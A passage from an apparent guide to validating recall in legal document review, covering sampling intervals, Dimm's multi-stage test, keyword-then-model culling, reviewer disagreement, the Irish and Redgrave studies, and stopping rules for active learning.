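His preferred method uses simulation. For the surfaced set and the discard set separately, a computer uses the sample to calculate how probable each possible number of relevant documents is. It then draws one number from each distribution, calculates recall from the pair, and repeats this 40,000 times. Dropping the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results leaves the 95% interval. For the TREC team, this interval was 45% to 93%, extending further below the estimate than above it.

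The distributions are beta-binomial, which accounts for the size of each set. They need a starting assumption about how common relevant documents are. Webber's starting assumption amounts to adding half a relevant and half an irrelevant document to each sample, so a sample with no relevant documents still allows for some missed ones. With a stratified sample, the computer draws a number for each group.

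Webber tested nine methods on simulated reviews where he knew the true recall. In a set modelled on the TREC Legal Track, the ordinary symmetrical 95% intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time. Intervals from a simpler method, which treated recall as a plain percentage of the relevant documents sampled, contained it 70% of the time. His preferred method reached 95% on average, though the figure may be higher or lower for a particular review. The intervals were also wide, averaging 28 percentage points, even though the simulated lawyers read about 4,000 documents per review.

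Ralph Losey's *Introducing "ei-Recall"* (e-Discovery Team, 2015) proposes a simpler alternative to Webber's formula, a recall range that needs only fractions. This works only when the number of relevant documents found is certain, not itself an estimate. Lawyers can then put each end of the elusion interval into the recall formula, as in the low-richness example, where the range was 59% to 83%.

Dimm describes earlier, worse shortcuts that proposed estimating the numerator and denominator of recall from separate samples of 385 documents each. At 1% richness, such a sample contains about four relevant documents. He cites a simulation by Grossman and Cormack in which these recall estimates were often wrong by 25 points or more, rather than the 5 points one might expect from the sample size.

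### Dimm's multi-stage test

Lawyers may only need to know whether recall is high enough, which can take less reading than estimating it. Suppose they would accept a review that found at least 300 of the 400 relevant documents in a random sample. At 300, the confidence interval around the 75% estimate would start at about 70%. With only 100 relevant documents in the sample, the review would need to have found 80 for a similar lower limit. This stricter rule is just as good at rejecting poor reviews, but it would also reject a review with a true recall of 80% about half the time.

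Dimm's solution is to start with a small sample and enlarge it only if the result is unclear. The lawyers first choose a dividing line, such as 75% recall. They draw documents at random from the whole collection until they have 25 relevant ones, then count how many of those the process had found. If the number is very high or very low, they stop. Otherwise they continue until they have 50, and so on.

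| Relevant documents in the sample | Reject if the process found | Accept if the process found |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14 or fewer | 24 or more |
| 50 | 32 or fewer | 43 or more |
| 100 | 69 or fewer | 82 or more |
| 200 | 145 or fewer | 156 or more |
| 400 | 300 or fewer | 301 or more |

Looking at the results five times would normally give a poor review five chances to pass by luck. Dimm therefore calculated all the limits together so that, across all five looks, a review with recall below 70% passes at most 2.5% of the time and one with recall above 80% fails at most 2.5% of the time. Darrell (2018), in *Difficulty of Recall Estimation*, checked this by simulating the test 5,000 times at each level. Reviews passed 97.9% of the time at 80% recall and 2.4% of the time at 70%. The limits account for five looks at one finished review, but not for repeating the test as the review goes on.

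The amount of reading depends on how good the review was. The figures below are Dimm's averages for a dividing line of 75%, converted into documents for a collection with 2% richness. Finding a fixed sample of 400 relevant documents would require reading 20,000 documents.

| True recall | Relevant documents needed, on average | Documents to read at 2% richness |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 272 | 13,600 |
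| 80% | 183 | 9,100 |
| 85% | 87 | 4,300 |
| 90% | 50 | 2,500 |
| 95% | 34 | 1,700 |

Dimm says the test typically requires reviewing about 200 ÷ richness or 100 ÷ richness documents, falling to 25 ÷ richness when recall is far above the threshold. At 2% richness, that is 10,000, 5,000 or 1,250 documents. A producing party that expects a test like this has a reason to find more relevant documents beforehand, since a shorter test offsets some of the extra work.

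An accept-on-zero test requires reviewing even fewer documents, about 12 ÷ richness with the same 70% minimum. But Dimm calculates that it rejects more reviews than it accepts unless recall is above 94%. The decision on a single borderline document can also turn a pass into a failure.

A review whose recall is exactly on the dividing line passes the multi-stage test only about half the time, so parties who consider 75% acceptable should set the line at 70% or lower. The test also can't provide a recall estimate. For example, a review with a true recall of 85% has about a 9% chance of passing at the first stage with 24 or 25 documents out of 25, and recall calculated from that sample would be at least 96%. Lawyers who have to report a recall figure to a court need one of the other designs.

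### Filters in series

In the ACEDS article's example, keywords with 50% recall followed by a model with 70% recall give an end-to-end recall of 35%. Of 1,000 relevant documents, 500 match the keywords, and the model finds 350 of those. Multiplying the recall of each filter in this way does not always give the right end-to-end recall.

Multiplying the recall percentages is valid if each one refers to the relevant documents that reached that step and all the steps use the same definition of relevance. The model's 70% has to mean 70% of the relevant documents that matched the keywords. The calculation is then 500/1,000 × 350/500 = 350/1,000, or 35%.

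The calculation can go wrong if the 70% was measured on a different set of documents. Suppose the lawyers tested the model on the whole collection, where it found 700 of the 1,000 relevant documents. Both the keywords and the model may easily find documents that contain the obvious words, in which case most of the 500 that matched the keywords would also be among the 700. If all of them were, end-to-end recall would be 50%. If the two filters overlapped as little as possible, it would be 20%. Multiplying the two recall figures gives the right answer only if the model does equally well on documents with and without the keywords, which is unlikely. A recall figure from a different lawsuit is even less reliable.

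Adding even a good filter can considerably reduce recall. Grossman and Cormack calculate that keywords, a model and human reviewers, each with 85% recall and applied in turn, would find 61% of the relevant documents, compared with 72% without the keywords. They therefore advise against using keywords before a model, but suggest very broad ones if the lawyers can't avoid it.

A court overlooked this problem in *In re Biomet*, a 2013 case about hip implants. Biomet had collected 19.5 million documents and used keywords to reduce them to 3.9 million before running its model. The plaintiffs wanted Biomet to run the model on everything. Judge Robert Miller refused to order this, partly because of the cost, and wrote that it would uncover only a "comparatively modest number of documents".

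Biomet estimated from its own samples that 1.37% to 2.47% of the whole collection and 0.55% to 1.33% of the documents without keywords were relevant, both with 99% confidence. Backstop LLP's *Federal court approves pre-predictive coding keyword filtration based on faulty math* (2013) calculates from these ranges that keyword recall was between 22% and 82%. If the model then found 75% of the relevant documents that remained, as the court hypothesized, end-to-end recall was between about 16% and 62%.

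Backstop sold competing software, and its range is too wide because it combines the lowest figure for one sample with the highest for the other. Both are unlikely to be that far off at once. If the samples were independent, a 99% interval for keyword recall would be roughly 36% to 78%. Using the middle of each range, the keywords excluded about 147,000 of 374,000 relevant documents, so the best estimate of keyword recall is 61%. With the hypothetical 75% recall for the model, end-to-end recall would be 46%. The basic criticism, that the court mistook low elusion for high recall, is therefore right. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2013) similarly criticised the court for relying on precision instead of recall. Running the model on everything might still have cost too much, but the judge underestimated what the plaintiffs would lose without it.

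The safest way to measure end-to-end recall is to draw one sample from the collection as it stood before the first cull. Suppose it contains 400 relevant documents, of which 200 match the keywords, 140 also pass the model, and reviewers correctly mark 126. End-to-end recall is 126 ÷ 400, or 31.5%. The lawyers don't need to multiply the recall rates of the separate steps or assume that the filters are independent. They can also see which step to fix first, because the keywords lost 200 relevant documents, the model 60 and the reviewers 14.

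The lawyers should keep the excluded documents, or at least a random sample of them, until validation is over. Grossman and Cormack recommend a stratified sample with separate groups for documents that reviewers marked as relevant, documents they rejected, documents the model excluded and documents the keywords excluded. The last group is often the largest and has the smallest share of relevant documents, which makes it expensive to sample well. Leaving it out saves money, but the estimate then covers recall only for the steps after the keyword search.

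### Documents that no sample can reach

A sample taken before the first cull still covers only what somebody collected. Documents outside the collection have no chance of selection, so weighting the sample can't correct for their absence. Oard and Webber mention that parties may agree not to search backup tapes or documents from before a certain date. Perhaps nobody copied the phone of an employee who sent relevant messages, or the messages no longer exist. When lawyers use keywords to retrieve files from cloud storage, the files that don't match never enter the collection, so a sample would have to come from the cloud storage itself to include them.

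Keywords and text-based models will miss files that the software can't read, such as a scanned letter with no searchable text, a password-protected spreadsheet or a voice recording. If such a file is in the collection and a person can open it, it can still be in the sample and count as a missed document. The lawyers must make sure that the software doesn't remove these files before they draw the sample. If nobody can open a file, its relevance remains unknown, and the lawyers should report the number of these files alongside the recall estimate.

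The requesting party can check what it receives for signs of missing material. The ACEDS article suggests looking for people who appear in relevant emails but whose files nobody searched, unexplained date gaps, mentions of reports or databases that are not in the production, and documents that appear in public filings but not in the production. It predicts that AI will make these checks affordable for small legal teams. A missing mailbox found this way is a reason to collect more documents, which the lawyers then have to sample too.

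## When the people marking the sample are wrong

Most of the calculations so far treat human decisions as correct. But reviewers, who read the documents that the filter surfaces, sometimes reject a relevant one. This lowers true recall, and a sample of unread documents can't reveal the loss. The markers who read the validation sample also misjudge documents sometimes, which changes the estimate of recall, in some cases by 40 points or more, but not true recall itself.

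### How often people disagree

Carelessness explains only some of these mistakes, because competent lawyers often disagree about whether the same document is relevant. In *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, Harbison, Grossman and colleagues describe an Irish lawsuit in which the administrators of a failed insurance company sued its former auditors for about $1 billion. Experienced barristers reviewed the documents in pairs. Both members of a pair had the same briefing, and each also read 10% of the other's documents.

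On these shared documents, the pairs agreed between 56% and 97% of the time, depending on the category. The 56% came from the second review of a category on which an earlier pair had agreed 89% of the time. Solicitors who knew the case well checked five of the reviews and disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other.

Reviewers' decisions also diverged as they worked. In one category, four barristers read similar batches at similar speeds. By batch 35, one was marking 3% of documents as relevant while another was marking 100%, and he continued for 17 more batches. Many disagreements were not limited to borderline documents. When the researchers replaced "relevant" and "not relevant" with a four-step scale, one pair of reviewers gave ratings at least two steps apart on 20% of about 2,400 documents.

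Simple agreement rates can make reviewers look more consistent than they are. Suppose two lawyers read the same 1,000 documents and each marks 100 as relevant, but they overlap on only 50. They agree on 900 documents, or 90%, mostly because they both rejected 850. Yet each marked only half of the documents the other marked relevant. Grossman and Cormack use this stricter measure and conclude that two equally competent teams would each accept no more than about 70% of the documents the other marked relevant. They also cite two studies in which human reviewers' recall averaged 59% and 50%.

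An independent marker's recall estimate reflects both missed documents and differences of opinion about relevance. Even a careful reading of the whole collection might score only about 70%. Because of such differences, the TREC researcher Ellen Voorhees put the practical limit at 65% recall and 65% precision in 2000. Cormack and Grossman (2017) point out that TAR has since done considerably better, and argue against treating human marks as absolute truth.

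If the same person marks the samples for two filters, the difference between their recall figures is usually more trustworthy than either figure alone, provided that the marker's mistakes don't favour one filter. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025), two more people marked every topic in a 2019 TREC test collection. Agreement between markers was low, but the ranking of the search systems remained stable.

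### Relevant documents that reviewers reject

In the ACEDS article's hypothetical review of five million documents, an elusion sample alone put recall at 76%, while sampling all three groups put it at 37%. (The author, Douglas Forrest, prints a total of 530,000 relevant documents in his table, but the groups add up to 605,000, the number he uses in his calculation.)

Almost all of the difference comes from wrong rejections. Removing the 25,000 irrelevant documents that reviewers accepted would lower recall only from 76% to 74%. Adding the 300,000 relevant documents they rejected lowers it to 37%.

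Lawyers can also use the three samples to decide what to read next. About 40% of the rejected documents were relevant, compared with 2% of the unread ones, so rereading the rejected documents would turn up relevant ones about 20 times as often as reading the unread ones. Lawyers who had only the elusion sample would probably lower the cut-off and read more of the unread documents instead.

Forrest suggests several ways a review could go this wrong. The instructions may change halfway through, lawyers may add new kinds of document without updating the instructions, or experienced reviewers may leave. In active learning, a wrong rejection also trains the model to rank similar documents lower. Grossman and Cormack dismiss the fear that a few wrong labels will ruin a good model, but a misunderstanding shared by the whole team is a more serious problem.

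Forrest invented his figures, and he has advised plaintiffs who wanted stricter validation. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) reports real figures from 169,000 documents in the Irish lawsuit. The researchers grouped 55 requests into ten categories, which ten barristers reviewed using two active-learning tools. Grossman and Cormack developed one tool, and the other was a leading commercial product, which Forrest identifies as Relativity's. The plan was to stop after three consecutive batches of 200 documents in which fewer than 5% were relevant.

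The researchers then estimated the commercial tool's recall in three ways. The first used the original reviewers' marks on an elusion sample, and the second used an independent marker's marks on the same sample. For the third, which covered six categories, an independent marker read a stratified sample without knowing the earlier decisions. The sample contained up to 5,600 documents, with 400 from each of ten groups that at least one tool had surfaced and 1,600 that neither had surfaced.

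| Category | Stratified sample, blind marker | Elusion sample, original reviewers | Same elusion sample, independent marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 24% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 42% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 55% | 91% | 40% |

In five of the six categories, the original reviewers' elusion sample gave a recall 16 to 36 points higher than the stratified sample did. In category 4 it was 14 points lower. O'Halloran and colleagues want lawyers to immediately stop using elusion tests.

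Their data show that the tests were unreliable, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The recall figures have no confidence intervals. Harbison and colleagues, writing about the same project, also report different stratified results for categories 1 and 3, 73% and 88%, which shrink the gap in category 3 from 20 points to one. Two of the five authors developed one of the tools, and the team ran elusion tests only on the rival product.

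They object that a small random sample is unlikely to contain relevant documents when richness is low, but their own design took only 1,600 documents from the unread group, fewer than the 2,395 they describe as typical for an elusion test. Their better argument is that the people who did the review often also mark the elusion sample, knowing that the work is nearly over and that they aren't supposed to find anything.

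### The Redgrave study

The law firm Redgrave's June 2026 study tested an active-learning tool and a language model on the same documents. The active-learning tool reported 100% recall, but an expert's sample gave 64%. According to Neil Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, the study used 45,004 documents from a public archive of the opioid maker Mallinckrodt's records. A document counted as relevant only if it showed compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard for US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances.

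A team of 24 reviewed the collection with Relativity's active-learning tool. Separately, the language model in Relativity's aiR for Review labelled the same documents. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the AI's output and marked 73 as relevant. Most of the results below come from *Results Are In*, an article by Robert Keeling, the Redgrave lawyer who led the study. The approximate 95% intervals are calculated from the percentages and the 73 relevant documents.

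| | Active learning with human reviewers | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 64% (52–75%) | 88% (78–94%) |
| Precision | 39% (30–48%) | 29% (23–35%) |
| Elusion | 3% | 1% |
| Human time | 1,123 hours | 18 hours |

In the sample, the human team missed 26 of the 73 relevant documents and the language model missed nine. This suggests that in the whole collection the team missed about 1,170 and the model about 400. Sampling error might explain the difference in precision, but the difference in recall is too large for that.

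The human team's elusion rate was 3%, while the tool's own sample contained nothing relevant, but the two figures cover different documents. The 3% covers every document the team did not mark as relevant, including those that reviewers read and rejected, whereas the tool sampled only the unread ones. The reviewers' wrong rejections, which Redgrave blamed, are probably the main reason for the gap, though there may be others. Cameron describes the elusion test as the team's own check, so the people who marked its sample may have misunderstood the standard in the same way as the reviewers.

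The human team's 64% recall is not quite comparable with the language model's 88%, because the team's figure was measured after people had read the documents and made their decisions, while the model's was measured before anyone had checked its selections. At 29% precision, the model would select about 10,000 of the 45,004 documents, which would take roughly 500 hours to read at the TREC pace. If reviewers correctly kept 80% of the relevant ones, recall would fall from 88% to about 70%, only slightly better than the team's result.

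Relativity makes both tools. It distributes the report through *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, which calls the study independent. The e-discovery company Cimplifi hosted the data and supplied the human reviewers. Its *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) describes the company as neutral and says the reviewers did not know they were part of a study. Neither company says who paid for the study, nor does Keeling. Redgrave specialises in e-discovery, and Keeling told Bloomberg Government, in *As AI Hits E-Discovery, Lawyers Go From Big Law to Boutique*, that language models had the potential to outperform older TAR. These interests are a reason for somebody else to repeat the study, although Cameron notes that the researchers counted close calls against the AI.

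### Ten changed decisions

After the blind review, the expert rechecked 151 documents that he had rejected and the language model had selected. This time he could read the model's reasons and the passages it cited. He changed ten of the documents to "relevant" and another six to "borderline".

If the ten changes were correct, the sample contained 83 relevant documents and the expert had originally missed 12% of them. The language model's recall would rise from 88% to 89%. The human team's would be between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of those ten documents it had found.

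Keeling presents the result as a benefit of combining people with AI, and notes that the expert usually kept his original decision. Cameron objects that the AI may have persuaded the expert without being right. No second expert checked the changes, and the researchers showed the original expert the AI's reasons only for documents he had rejected. Every change to "relevant" therefore counted in the model's favour. Showing him the AI's reasons for rejecting documents he had accepted would have taken little work, because there were only about nine.

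The objection is good, but Cameron overstates it when he writes that the study detected automation bias, the tendency to examine polished work less carefully. Without a second expert, nobody can tell whether the AI misled the first one or corrected him. Cameron also calls 12% a minimum because the test ran in only one direction. Running it the other way could have removed documents from the relevant pile, but it wouldn't have revealed more that the expert had missed. Any such documents would be among the more than 750 that both he and the AI had rejected, which he did not reread.

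Cameron proposes repeating the experiment in both directions and having an independent expert judge the changes. Including some deliberately wrong explanations would also show how easily a fluent argument can change an expert's mind.

### How a marker's mistakes distort recall

An expert who misses 12% of relevant documents distorts a recall estimate only a little. Marking irrelevant documents as relevant can distort it far more, because an elusion sample contains so many of them.

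Suppose a review has found 8,000 relevant documents and left 1,000,000 in the discard set, of which 2,000 are relevant. True recall is 80%. The marker recognises 90% of relevant documents and wrongly accepts 1% of irrelevant ones. A sample of 2,400 documents from the discard set will contain about five relevant ones, and the marker will usually recognise four or five of them. But the marker will also accept about 24 irrelevant ones. With about 28 documents marked relevant, the lawyers will estimate that the review missed about 11,700 and that recall is about 40%.

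| Relevant documents recognised | Irrelevant documents wrongly accepted | Apparent number missed | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2,000 | 80% |
| 90% | 0% | 1,800 | 82% |
| 50% | 0% | 1,000 | 89% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 2,798 | 74% |
| 90% | 1% | 11,780 | 40% |

If true recall is 80%, a marker who overlooks half of the relevant documents would raise the recall estimate by only 9 points, while one who wrongly accepts one irrelevant document in 100 would halve it. The confidence interval does not account for these errors. With 28 of 2,400 sampled documents marked relevant, it runs from 32% to 51%, well below the true figure. A larger sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong estimate.

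The effect depends on how rare relevant documents are. In the running example, 5% of the 960,000 discarded documents are relevant. The same marker would estimate elusion at 5.45%, which would lower estimated recall from 40% to 38%.

In principle, the lawyers could correct for the mistakes:

true elusion = (apparent elusion − f) ÷ (s − f)

Here, s is the share of relevant documents that the marker recognises and f is the share of irrelevant documents that the marker wrongly accepts. With an apparent elusion of 1.178%, s = 90% and f = 1%, the formula gives the correct elusion of 0.2%. But the lawyers would need to know f very precisely. If they thought it was 0.8%, they would calculate a recall of 65%, and at 1.1% they would get 90%. Measuring f to within 0.2 points would require checking about 9,500 irrelevant documents, far more than the elusion sample contains.

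This helps to explain the erratic results in the Irish study. In category 9, recall was 91% by the original reviewers' marks and 40% by the independent marker's. If the sample was a typical 2,395 documents, the published figures imply that the original reviewers marked about two as relevant and the independent marker about 24. Either set of marks could be wrong. The stratified sample put recall between the two, at 55%.

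Category 10 covered everything about the administrators' management of the company, and the documents came from three people who had worked as administrators, so a reviewer could read the request as covering almost anything in the collection. The original reviewers must have marked less than 1% of the elusion sample as relevant, and the independent marker almost a third. Estimated recall fell from 89% to 15%, which contradicts O'Halloran and colleagues' claim that finding many relevant documents in an elusion sample hardly lowers the estimate.

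Harbison and colleagues think that markers apply a stricter standard to an elusion sample than reviewers do during the review, because finding fewer relevant documents improves the result. The calculation then compares documents found under a generous definition of relevance with documents missed under a narrow one. The definition of category 6 was ambiguous enough for markers to justify rejecting almost everything, and the two elusion estimates were 98% and 100%. But bias can't be the whole explanation, because independent markers, who had no review of their own to defend, raised the estimate in category 7 from 67% to 93%.

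### Reducing marking errors

Markers should read a mixed sample without knowing where each document came from or what anyone decided about it. Grossman and Cormack suggest 400 documents that reviewers accepted, 400 that they rejected and 1,600 that the model excluded. This sample of 2,400 is no larger than a typical elusion sample, but it can also reveal the reviewers' mistakes. If the lawyers used keywords first, they need to sample another 1,600 from the documents that didn't match.

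The marker should also be independent of the review. According to Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, a recall estimate means little if the same decisions are used to train the model, decide when to stop and test the result. They describe two ways to build blind marking into the review instead of leaving it until the end. An independent marker can still be wrong, as category 10 shows, and someone new to the case may need examples and a clear definition of relevance before starting.

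Where relevant documents are rare, the quickest safeguard is to check everything marked relevant a second time. In the worked example, that means 28 documents, or less than an hour and a half of reading. If the second check removes the 24 mistakes, the recall estimate rises from 40% to about 82%. But a second check also gives a producing party a chance to argue away inconvenient documents. The lawyers should therefore mix in some documents that the marker rejected and hide the first decision from the second reader. They should also log every change, with the reason and the name of the person who made it, and report recall before and after the check. If the second reader can see an AI's explanation, the log should include that too.

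Another option, which Grossman and Cormack mention but say is rare in practice, is to have three people mark each document and go with the majority. If three markers in the worked example made their mistakes independently, the majority would recognise 97% of relevant documents and wrongly accept only 0.03% of irrelevant ones. The recall estimate would be 78%, close to the true 80%. But this would take 360 hours of reading instead of 120, and real markers don't make their mistakes independently. Three people given the same misleading instructions are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

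Some errors are easier to prevent during the review. The shared 10% in the Irish project quickly revealed when two barristers' decisions were diverging, although it did not stop the divergence. Asking reviewers to keep fewer questions in mind may also help. eDiscovery Today's *Three New TAR Articles* (2024) summarises a companion experiment in which reviewers were slower and less consistent with 55 separate requests than with fewer, broader categories.

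### The case for sampling only the discards

An elusion sample measures something narrower, the number of relevant documents the model left unread. Redgrave's report called the tool's 100% figure "an accurate statement about the discards". That slightly overstates what a sample can show, but the researchers were right that the two recall figures measured different things. Lawyers deciding whether to lower the cut-off need a separate figure for the unread documents.

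If 2,400 unread documents include nothing relevant, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.125%, or 1,250 missed documents in a discard set of a million. The mixed sample of the same size includes only 1,600 unread documents, so its limit would be about 1,900. The elusion sample is therefore better for checking the model alone.

It is also simpler and usually cheaper, because the lawyers don't need to mix several groups together or pay an outside expert to reread documents their own team has already judged. In a small case, a separate check of the rejected documents may be enough to cover the reviewers' mistakes. If the lawyers hand over the model's selections without reading them, there are no human rejections to check, but they still need to sample what they hand over.

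Despite these advantages, an elusion sample alone doesn't justify claiming high recall for a review in which people rejected thousands of documents, and two US courts have refused to accept one for that purpose. Lawyers who use an elusion sample should report how many documents they sampled, how many of those were relevant and the upper limit on relevant documents in the unread pile, without converting the result into a recall figure for the whole review.

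## Deciding when a learning filter may stop

The samples described so far test a discard set that already exists. In active learning, there is no discard set until the lawyers stop reading. Whoever decides when to stop therefore also decides which documents nobody will see, without knowing the recall.

### The loop

In active learning, the model retrains on the lawyers' decisions and then picks the next batch for them to review. To start, it needs at least one relevant example, which can be a written description of the topic. In AutoTAR, a well-known version by Cormack and Grossman, the first batch is a single document and each later batch is about 10% larger than the last. The model also needs irrelevant examples, so AutoTAR temporarily treats a random selection of unread documents as irrelevant. When richness is low, nearly all of these documents are in fact irrelevant.

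The loop finds most relevant documents quickly. Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, simulated AutoTAR on 94 collections of research papers that people had already screened. On average, it reached 95% recall after screening 22% of the collection. The researchers could identify that point because they already knew which papers were relevant, but lawyers in a real review can't tell when they have reached it.

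### Why a falling rate of new finds is weak evidence

Lawyers commonly stop when recent batches contain few relevant documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) gives the economic argument for this. If 2% of a batch is relevant, the lawyers must read about 50 documents to find the next relevant one, which takes two and a half hours at the TREC pace. At some point that is no longer worth the money. But this argument about cost doesn't show that recall is high, because a low rate of new finds, like low elusion, can occur at very different levels of recall.

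Knowing exactly what share of the unread documents is relevant is not enough to determine recall. Suppose two reviews of 10,000 documents have each found 500 relevant ones, and 2% of the unread documents are relevant in both. The review with the better model found its 500 after reading 1,000 documents, so it has missed 180 and its recall is 74%. The other read 5,000, so it has missed 100 and its recall is 83%. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020) make this point with a similar comparison in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*.

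The lawyers know the rate of relevant documents only in the last batch, which the model chose, and not among the unread documents. If the model ranks well, the rate in the rest of the queue is even lower. But the model may also have scored a whole type of relevant document too low, as Ahmadia and colleagues warn. If it has learned only from emails about prices, the batches will stop containing relevant documents when those emails run out, even if nobody has opened any of the relevant spreadsheets that list the same deals under code names.

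Long runs of irrelevant papers occur in the middle of reviews. Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026), in *When to stop reviewing*, simulated 35,000 screenings of five collections with ASReview, a free active-learning tool for research papers. In a collection of 975 papers, the longest gap between two relevant ones was 61% of the collection, or nearly 600 irrelevant papers. In a collection of 8,793, it was 16%, or about 1,400. No fixed number of consecutive irrelevant papers worked as a stopping rule for all five collections.

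Requiring a rule to find every relevant paper is stricter than most reviews need, but a rule can often miss a lower target too. When Callaghan and Müller-Hansen stopped their simulated reviews after 50 irrelevant papers in a row, 39% of the reviews had found less than 95% of the relevant papers.

### Testing until the review passes

A random sample gives better evidence, but only if chance in the sample doesn't determine when the lawyers stop. Suppose they want 80% recall and have set aside a random sample containing 10 relevant documents. After each batch, they check how many of the 10 the review has reached, and they stop at eight. If the sampled documents happen to come up earlier than other relevant documents, the lawyers can stop before reaching 80% recall and still report 80%.

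Reviewers commonly stop once they have found 80% of a random sample of relevant documents. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) proves that this practice is biased. In a large collection, a review that stops at the eighth of 10 sampled documents has an average recall of 8 ÷ 11, or 73%, and about 68% of such reviews stop short of the 80% target. With 100 relevant documents in the sample, average recall rises to 79%, but 56% of reviews still stop too early.

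Repeating an elusion test after each further round of reading causes the same problem. If an inadequate review has a 5% chance of passing a single test and hardly improves between tests, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) explains that the lawyers need a fresh sample for a retest even if all they learned from the old one was that the filter had failed. To limit the total risk of wrongly passing a filter over several retests, they can also fix the error rates in advance. For example, they could plan for up to five tests, each on a fresh sample and with a 1% chance of wrongly passing the filter, which keeps the total risk at 5% or less. To rule out elusion above 1%, each test would then need a sample of 459 documents with none relevant, compared with 299 for a single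 test at 5%.

If the model has stopped learning and the lawyers only have to choose a cut-off, they can use a method that takes less work. Before testing anything, they list the possible cut-offs and set a maximum number of missed documents. They test the most generous cut-off first, move to stricter ones as long as the tests pass, and use the last one that passed. Each test can allow the full 5% chance of passing by luck. Stricter cut-offs never miss fewer documents, so the lawyers choose a cut-off that is too strict only if the first such cut-off passes by luck. If they started with the strictest and moved to more generous ones after each failure, each test of a cut-off that was too strict would add another chance of error.

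### Fixing the count in advance

Lewis and colleagues avoid the bias by calculating beforehand how many sampled documents the review must reach. Their rule has four steps:

1. The lawyers draw random documents from the whole collection, and a marker reads them until the sample contains a chosen number of relevant ones.
2. They hide these marks from the model and the reviewers. The documents themselves stay in the queue.
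3. They choose a target recall and a confidence level and calculate the required count.
4. They run the review as usual and stop when it has reached that many of the relevant documents in the sample.

The smallest sample that works for 80% recall at 95% confidence contains 14 relevant documents, and the review must reach all of them before it stops. If the review stopped with recall below 80%, each sampled document would have had less than a 0.8 chance of being reached. The chance of reaching all 14 would then be less than 0.8¹⁴, or 0.044, which is under the permitted 5%. With 13 documents, that chance could be as high as 0.055, which is over the limit.

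A larger sample allows some misses. For a sample with r relevant documents and a target recall of t, the required count is the smallest j for which

C(r, j) tʲ(1 − t)ʳ⁻ʲ + … + C(r, r) tʳ ≤ 0.05

The left side is the binomial probability of reaching at least j of the r documents when recall is exactly t. The table uses counts from Lewis and colleagues. The average recall in the last column is j ÷ (r + 1).

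| Relevant documents in the sample | Stop after reaching | Documents to sample at 2% richness | Average recall at the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 700 | 93% |
| 22 | 21 | 1,100 | 91% |
| 30 | 28 | 1,500 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 7,900 | 85% |

The lawyers can check the count as often as they like, because a review reaches the 135th sampled document only once. The rule also works with any reading order, even if somebody adds keyword searches halfway through. The sample size needs some care, because a sample with 21 relevant documents is worse than one with 14. The review must still reach every relevant document in the sample, so on average it will have to go further.

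Cormack and Grossman had earlier proposed a special case, the Target method, in which a review stops after reaching all 10 sampled relevant documents. They promised 70% recall with 95% confidence, but Lewis and colleagues calculate that the method guarantees slightly more than 74%. In the simulations by Bron and colleagues, 97% of reviews that used it reached 70% recall.

Unlike these rules, an older method estimates how many relevant documents there are and stops the review once it has found that many or a set share of them. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen work through an example with 20,000 documents, 500 of them relevant, and an initial random sample of 1,000. If the reviewers aim for 95% of the estimated total, they stop too early 48% of the time. In another 29% of cases, the estimate is so high that they never reach the target and read every document.

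Lewis and colleagues count a relevant document as found once a reviewer has read it, even if the reviewer then rejects it. Given the previous section, this is an important gap in the guarantee. Mistakes in marking the sample can also add a lot of reading. If the marker wrongly includes one irrelevant document among the 14, the model may rank it near the bottom, and the lawyers will then have to read almost the whole collection to reach it.

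### The cost of overshooting

Even without a marking error, small samples often make reviews run too long. Lewis and colleagues tested their rule on about 161,000 news stories, using nine topics and 100 random samples of each size. On one difficult topic, where about 3% of the stories were relevant, the review with the unluckiest sample of 14 ran to 152,324 documents because the model had ranked one of the 14 near the end. On another topic, the worst case with 14 sampled documents required reading 14 times as many documents as the worst case with 30.

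Relevant documents become sparser further down the queue, so each additional point of recall requires more reading. For most topics, reading more documents for the sample therefore reduced the total reading in the worst cases. On the difficult topic, the worst-case total was lowest with 129 relevant documents in the sample. The exception was an easy topic with a richness of 0.24%. The model found all the relevant documents within the first 6,400, so overshooting could not add much reading, while each extra relevant document in the sample meant reading about 410 irrelevant ones.

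Earlier evaluations treated recall above the target as a bonus, but Lewis and colleagues point out that a party required to give its opponent 80% of the relevant documents does not want to give it 90%.

### Sampling what is left

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen sample at the end of the review. The reviewers use active learning for a while, then switch to reading the remaining documents in random order. After each one, they ask how many relevant documents must have been left at the switch for recall still to be below the target:

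K = (relevant documents found so far ÷ target recall) − relevant documents found before the switch + 1, rounded down

They then calculate the chance of finding so few relevant documents since the switch if K relevant documents had been left at that point. The hypergeometric distribution gives this chance because they never draw the same document twice. They stop when the chance falls below 5%.

The rule requires a lot of extra reading when relevant documents are rare. One test collection had 47 relevant papers out of 5,999. The simulated review passed 95% recall with 45 found and 5,029 papers unread. To stop there, the reviewers would have to rule out three or more relevant papers among the 5,029, which means reading about 3,200 of them at random and finding none relevant. In a collection with 240 relevant papers, they would have to rule out 13 or more among 3,369 unread papers, and reading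 about 690 would be enough.

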